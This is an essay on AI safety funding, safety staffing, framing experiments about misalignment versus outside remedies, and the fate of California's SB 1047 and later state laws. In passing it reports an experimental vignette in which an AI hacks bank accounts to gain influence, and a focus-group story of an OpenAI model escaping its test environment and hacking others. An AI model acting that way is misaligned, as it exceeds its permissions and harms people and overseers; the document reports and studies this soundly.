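The largest grants are for technical work, but they don't go to the companies that build the leading models. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an independent laboratory. Grants under its call for governance proposals typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two technical grants are exceptional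 while the governance range is typical. Still, Longview Philanthropy listed American policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported in 2025.

Some of this money pays directly for external constraints. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits, certification of data centres and off-switches among his priorities. The OpenAI Foundation may have a conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. It can fund good research on model safety and still lose money if a regulator delays OpenAI's next product. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

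### How many people work on safety, and for whom

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Non-technical staff went from a quarter of the field to almost half in three years, although longer lists of organisations probably explain some of the rise. Non-technical work grew faster than technical research over this period, even if worry about misalignment crowded out some work on policy.

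The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together, these four companies employ about 15% of the technical staff listed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 people on the same list. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, and the staff of several campaign groups.

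The company figures are probably too low. The author based an intuitive guess for each organisation on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Readers found the numbers surprisingly small, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) separately estimated that four companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their workforce, with around 200 of them at OpenAI.

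The difference between 15 and 200 people at OpenAI is too large to be a counting error. The field survey covers teams that work full time on technical safety research, whereas Olson's estimate covers safety-oriented roles more broadly. Even if all 373 did technical work and replaced the 90 in the survey, the companies would employ only about two-fifths of technical safety staff.

Neither count includes most of the people who would make outside remedies work. Judges who hear chatbot cases, insurers who price the risk and officials who investigate mergers don't belong to AI safety organisations. "Non-technical AI safety" is therefore a much narrower category than external constraints on AI companies.

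### Why technical work might attract more

Funders and researchers might favour technical work even if the word misalignment had no influence on them.

Access to information matters most for research on harm after deployment. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how the model replies and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few released collections of chats, which would explain why universities publish little on the subject. They also think companies fear that evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation in the records could help someone sue. That would explain why companies publish even less than universities.

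Technical work is also good for business. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Both companies have since turned further toward sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that over about a year, sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Although commercial usefulness explains why a company would pay for alignment research, it doesn't explain why a charity would give $160 million for it.

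Pay affects where people work more than what they study. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described rival companies using very high salaries and strict noncompete agreements to keep elite researchers. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger salary and computing budgets so they can compete. This makes technical grants larger even if the number of researchers stays the same.

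Donors also choose work they think they can usefully fund. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time and that it wants to make large grants to teams it trusts. A foundation that is short of staff rather than money has reason to prefer projects that can absorb large sums, and a laboratory that buys computing power can do so more easily than a small group of lawyers. Many Coefficient Giving staff also expect AI to transform society soon, perhaps within a few years. That belief could favour either legal or technical work, because new laws and basic research both take years.

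Strauss and colleagues add an explanation closer to the critics' own, arguing that concern about existential risk (human extinction or permanent ruin) led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. Their history is plausible, but their data can't separate this influence from commercial incentives. Tallinn's giving also shows that a donor can fear extinction from AI and still fund work on liability laws.

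### Can safety staff restrain their employers?

Even a small safety team would matter a great deal if it could stop a dangerous release. In 2026, a series of departures led to a public dispute over safety teams' power to do this.

In February, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes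 him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He had already founded LawZero, a non-profit that Fortune (2025) reported had raised $30 million to build safer models away from commercial pressure. He therefore has an institution to promote, though he founded it well before the autumn's resignations.

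The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

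The public record doesn't settle whether the researchers broke the rules. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, decided whether its staff had broken them and chose the penalty. Even an independent-minded employee who checks a model for danger is part of an in-house fix. Sharma and Korbak co-wrote a paper on chatbots that flatter users, which Strauss and colleagues list among the few notable company studies of problems after deployment. One has since resigned, and a different company has fired the other.

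The departures still can't show that safety staff have no influence, because resignations make news, while an employee who persuades a company to delay a release may not be free to mention it. Some people who share the fear have stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September he gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within ten years, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

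Safety researchers who leave AI companies can now find other work more easily. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and the foundation thinks many employees of frontier developers could achieve more by starting their own projects. But they would lose access to unreleased models and to records of how people use the released ones. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics limited samples of these records and give accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators be able to demand whatever they need. If a law required this, safety researchers would lose much less by leaving.

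## Does the way AI harm is described change which remedies people support?

The critique assumes that people favor remedies aimed at whatever they see as the cause. Political scientists and psychologists have tested versions of that idea for decades, mostly on subjects such as poverty, crime and climate change. Experiments on AI are newer, and most measure whom people blame but not which laws they want.

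### Frames, causes and remedies

In communication research, to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). A frame need not do all four. For example, "the model was misaligned" names a cause but, at least on its face, doesn't specify a remedy.

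Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War, American news covered the debate over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, but rarely mentioned negotiation. Critics of alignment research fear that debates about training methods will similarly leave out liability. But Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs.

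The political scientist Shanto Iyengar used television news to test the link between cause and remedy. He showed some viewers episodic reports about a particular person or event, and others thematic reports about general conditions. Viewers who saw episodic reports on poverty were more likely to hold poor people responsible for being poor, while those who saw thematic reports pointed to the economy or failed government programmes. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that television's reliance on episodic reports directs blame toward private actors and away from government. If this holds for AI, a report about one chatbot's bad behaviour should make viewers think less about missing regulation.

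Iyengar's earlier article *How Citizens Think about National Issues* separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. The critique that treating AI harm as misalignment steers remedies toward technical fixes inside AI companies assumes that people who see a technical cause will also favor a technical remedy. But people who fear misalignment and want a ban see a technical cause and favor a legal remedy.

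Framing effects also don't always appear. Simmons (2019) described a police shooting in terms of either the officer's excellent record or racial differences between the police department and the community. The evidence for a framing effect was inconclusive, but people's race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed.

### Whom people blame when an AI system acts on its own

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closest to comparing misalignment with misuse. About 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. In the first, the user told it to. In the second, the user asked it only to make money, and the system chose to do so by hacking. In the third, the system also chose the goal, in order to gain more influence over society. Participants then rated how much the user and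 the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose goal and method | 73 | 49 |

So people place the cause in the system when it departs from its instructions. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly causal too, and assigned less responsibility to the user but not to the AI. The three stories also describe different events, so the experiment can't show what happens when two people describe the same event differently. The questions covered causes, blame and foresight, but not regulation.

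Wording alone seems to have less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, in two versions. One described nobody as understanding how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. Human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings, or to views on losing control of AI and on safety testing. A thesis on AI advisers, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, also found no significant effect from humanised wording alone.

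A study reported in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* points the other way. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and hobbies. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more, and they gave less blame to the company when they had to divide it. The results may differ because a name and hobbies suggest a human-like mind much more strongly than a verb like "think" does.

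An AI system can't be a defendant, so any fault jurors assign to it has to be reassigned. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. Just over a third assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, part of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Contributory negligence bars a victim with any share of the fault from compensation, so under that rule even a small shift can leave the victim with nothing.

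Saying "the AI did it" could weaken an external constraint in this way. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, so their study shows where people placed the blame, but not what led them to place it there.

### Can a mild remedy displace a stronger one?

Behavioural scientists have had a similar dispute. Many of them promote nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) write that they had long expected such individual-level measures to solve large social problems cheaply. They now think this was a mistake, because the results were modest and the approach led researchers to treat problems as matters of individual behaviour (the i-frame) when the trouble lay in the system (the s-frame). They add that companies opposed to regulation and taxes have long encouraged the i-frame.

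The journal published 33 commentaries with the article, and others replied elsewhere. In *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, Andreas and Jabakhanji (2023) blame neoliberalism. Their argument resembles the weak claim about alignment, that companies use the framing because it suits them.

Experiments have also tested whether nudges crowd out stronger policies. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, complained that the only source anyone gave for this idea was a newspaper opinion piece that Loewenstein had co-written. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein recall that this complaint prompted them to run six experiments. They asked people to imagine being a policymaker who could introduce a carbon tax. Some participants were also offered a nudge that would give electricity customers renewable power unless they opted out, and they could choose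 both policies.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for tax, no nudge or tax offered first | Support for tax, nudge available or offered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge, on pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of offers varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
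| Same, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Taken individually, three of the gaps (both repeats and the last experiment) are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them. The average effect across all the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but clearly above zero. The pension nudge had no effect, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. The graduates, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, were no more resistant than anyone else.

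The effect went away when people learned more. When the researchers explained that the nudge would cut emissions only a little, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who got the nudge first and no explanation. Telling people that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes also raised support, to 73%. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

In the AI case, an in-house fix would correspond to the nudge, and a licence or liability law to the tax. The comparison is imperfect because voters expect to pay a carbon tax through their own bills, which gives them a motive to believe in the cheap alternative, whereas an AI developer is the first to pay for licensing its model. More importantly, the offer of an easy solution displaced the tax, and a company that announces it has aligned its model is making such an offer. A campaigner who warns that nobody knows how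 to align these models is doing nearly the opposite, and is closer to the researchers who explained how little the nudge would achieve. If crowding out happens with AI, reassurance is therefore a more likely cause than talk of misalignment.

### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related complaint, that fear of human extinction distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each group saw five headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except a control group, which saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of producing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

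The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the estimated effect was slightly positive in the third and largest experiment.

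*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as settling the question and calls the distraction claim simply untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because reading five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce years of news coverage, and the experiments didn't measure how funders or legislators divide their time. They also compared different harms, whereas the critique of misalignment concerns different explanations of the same harm. The second experiment included questions on AI policy, but the main article doesn't report the answers.

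Other work suggests that alarm about AI, if anything, makes people want more government involvement. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk all raised support for regulating AI. The hopeful message raised it most, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work, while the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. In a separate part of their study, Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles warning of AI catastrophe, and the readers then had less confidence in safety testing. This suggests that alarm makes a technical fix look worse, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the change.

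People who campaign for regulation have drawn their own conclusions about which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children did best. The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August and recommends a story in three steps (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The story starts with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophe. The second step is a misalignment story meant to win support for legal guardrails. Focus groups can't measure how much that step adds, but its inclusion shows that people campaigning for regulation think it helps.

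### What the polls show

American voters already support substantial outside control of AI companies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In the survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 62% preferred government-led standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. When asked about AI smarter than humans, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can show they can control it.

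That last figure is probably the least reliable, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when offered no alternative. Support for a halt depended heavily on the alternative. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Both options in the second comparison were external constraints, not in-house fixes.

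The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". These were eight different proposals, so the spread doesn't measure the effect of wording. The poll also didn't vary the explanation of AI's dangers. It can show that many people want mandatory testing, but not whether hearing the word "misalignment" would change their support.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulations in December 2025. The regulations varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose safety over innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points. The margin for government over company control was about a quarter as large. Respondents in the United States, Britain,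 Germany and China preferred government control, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

The margin of about three points is much smaller than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The institute asked American voters about control alone, while Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents weigh control against two other features. Still, people seem to care more about whether rules put safety first than about who runs them, so a company might satisfy many voters with a convincing safety plan of its own.

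### An experiment that would isolate the word

None of these experiments compares people who read about an incident described as misalignment with people who read about the same incident described as company carelessness. That comparison would test the critique directly, and the carbon-tax results suggest also varying whether the company offers a fix.

The incident could be the case where an AI system hacked bank accounts after its user asked it to make money. Some people in each group would also read that the company had retrained the model and considered the problem solved. Participants would answer separate questions about who caused the harm and who should deal with it, then rate each of four remedies: retraining, licensing, liability and a pause.

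If the word "misalignment" itself moves people toward technical fixes, it should do so even when no one has mentioned retraining. If people are instead reassured by the company's fix, support for licensing and liability should drop only among those who read about that fix, whichever description of the harm they got.

Such a study would have to be large. If 70% of one group supports a licensing law, researchers need about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%, as in the first carbon-tax experiment. They need almost 1,400 per group to detect a fall to 65%. They should also recruit legislative staff, because the public policy graduates in the carbon-tax study gave up the stronger measure about as readily as the general public did.

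## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 show?

A bill is better evidence of what campaigners want than a survey of what people say they would accept, because campaigners have to write down who must do what and who can punish a breach. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California, where most of the leading AI developers are based. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. If that fear steers people toward fixes inside AI companies, the bill should have left safety to the developers, but it did so only in part.

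### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the computation thresholds, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

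The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition covered other similarly serious harms but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

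The weapons and cyberattack clauses mostly concern misuse, but the clause on models acting with little oversight also covers misalignment. So does a reporting rule that would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if a model did something no user had requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Fear of misalignment was also an argument for passing the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis praised the bill as a strong basis for oversight, and justified it on the grounds that people might lose control of autonomous AI and that humanity might die out as a result.

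Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests, safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to cover the risk that someone would later modify the model, for instance by removing its safeguards. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full version on request, and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out.

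Regardless of the protocol, one clause barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause also barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The developer would judge the risk first, but a court could disagree.

Developers also had to be able to halt training promptly and switch off every copy of the model that they controlled. The shutdown rule therefore didn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

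From 2026, each developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year. A state agency would write binding rules for the audits, with the approval of a nine-member board whose members could not have a financial interest in the companies it regulated. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

The bill's whistleblower rules would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who went to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. They could have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, supported the bill partly for this reason. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports his account that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand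 users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. But the bill protected reports to no outsiders except those two state offices, so it would not have covered a conversation with METR, the outside tester at the centre of OpenAI's 2026 dispute with three researchers it fired.

The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics, start-ups and others who could not afford to build their own. A bill about catastrophe thus included a remedy for concentrated ownership of computing power. But this was the bill's weakest part, because it would take effect only if the legislature later funded it, and even then it required only a plan for the cluster.

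The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court for an order to stop it. A court could fine developers mainly when a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages.

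SB 1047 left some control with the company but gave outsiders a strong role, judged by three tests: who sets the standard, who checks it and who can stop the company. The company would write its own protocol, but a court would decide whether it had taken reasonable care. The court would consider the protocol's quality, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

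### What the August amendments removed

Wiener cut the bill back on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The largest change removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and issued safety guidance. An existing agency took over a smaller set of its duties.

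The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, whereas earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and a company that acts as a sensible developer would can meet it and still cause a disaster. Wiener dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices.

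Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Companies now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts had required them to send only to the Frontier Model Division. The rules for auditors became binding, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the findings could be fined. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, to reassure people who build on open models.

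### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, which organises young people against AI harms, and Economic Security California Action. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by the senator's office, Teri Olle of the latter group said it was long past time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". So people worried about extinction and people worried about corporate power supported the same bill. Unions and Hollywood artists also supported it, according to the sponsors' list in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

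OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. His claim is nearly right, because although the letter objected to giving state bodies power over national security risks, it did not say that any particular duty was impossible to carry out.

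Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta, which publishes the parameters of its Llama models, had objections more specific to its business. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for open-source developers. Nobody can recall a published model, so a duty to foresee what others will do with it is a greater burden for Meta than for a company that sells access.

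In a letter dated 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which then held stakes in nearly a hundred AI companies, argued that the threshold would soon cover start-ups, that the perjury rule would frighten founders, and that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. Later amendments addressed some of these complaints, including the one about perjury.

Anthropic changed its position. On 23 July it told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if the legislature rewrote much of it (Anthropic, 2024). It argued that companies should have to publish a safety plan, but that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, regulators would act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to produce or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened,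 a defective plan would count against the company in court.

The legislature adopted many of these proposals, including the one to remove the Frontier Model Division. It kept the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and did not ask him to sign.

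Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Employees often disagreed with their employers. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), staff of leading AI companies signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for their companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. The sponsors counted more than 120 signatories.

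Academics were divided too. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), three prominent AI researchers and a Harvard law professor called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it created no licensing system and did not make companies ask permission before training a model. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed the bill, and CalChamber (2024) publicised letters against it from researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models would overtake American ones within a year. Although the bill never became law, Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models.

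Some opponents had no frontier model to protect. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would harm open-source developers and concentrate AI further in a few large companies.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave it final approval 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office announced slightly different tallies at the time. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

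Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

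Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that California had no role in risks to national security. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener answered that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is partly fair, since a governor worried about small models could have asked for a lower threshold. But Newsom's two points are consistent if he wanted the state to regulate AI by how people use it.

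### Evidence for and against the critique

The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted a duty that the attorney general could enforce in court. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but about three-quarters of the legislators who voted supported it. People who feared losing control of AI wanted legal limits on the labs as well as research inside them. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that describing the danger as misalignment leads people to neglect outside constraints.

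The fight over SB 1047 better supports the weaker claim, that companies resist outside constraints however AI harm is described. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI said little about alignment research. It praised voluntary commitments but based its case mainly on competition with China and the proper role of the federal government.

Opponents of the bill also used an argument usually associated with critics of the labs, that danger depends on how people use a model. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse", and Newsom made a similar point about high-risk settings. Both resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model. Critics offer this argument as a way to widen the range of remedies, but here it became a reason to reject an external constraint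 on developers. Newsom had at least acted on the idea by signing more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before his veto.

The content of the duty supports the critics. Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". In its August letter, Anthropic likewise described the required protocols as similar to the frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI already had, and saw an advantage in leaving the details to each company. As the bill moved through the legislature, amendments gave more weight to each company's own protocol and removed the new public regulator.

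Lobbying explains part of that change. Another reason is that in 2024 there were no agreed, tested safety standards for a legislature to copy into law. Meta opposed the bill because there were no accepted benchmarks for the tests it required. Anthropic, which came closer to supporting the bill, cited the same gap as a reason to let companies write their own plans. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product.

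Anthropic expected that to change. It wrote in its August letter that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, once best practices were better established, as they are for aircraft and cars. That period is nearly over, so the laws that followed are a fair test of whether company-written plans were temporary.

### What survived in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to write SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it outright. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

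SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and proposal for CalCompute. It dropped the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement, the identity checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It added a requirement that developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Late amendments made these summaries confidential and removed the assessments from the public disclosure rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

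New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
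| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million |

California's 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic had asked for in 2024, while New York went back to the shorter one. The fines were weakened much more than the deadlines. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that RAISE covers, and a smaller share for larger ones. Bad publicity probably does more than a fine that small to make a large company keep its promises.

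Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to do so. The audit adds an outside check, but the company still writes the plan that the auditor reviews.

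No state has restored the release ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented this. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but a more neutral source describes the laws in a similar way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

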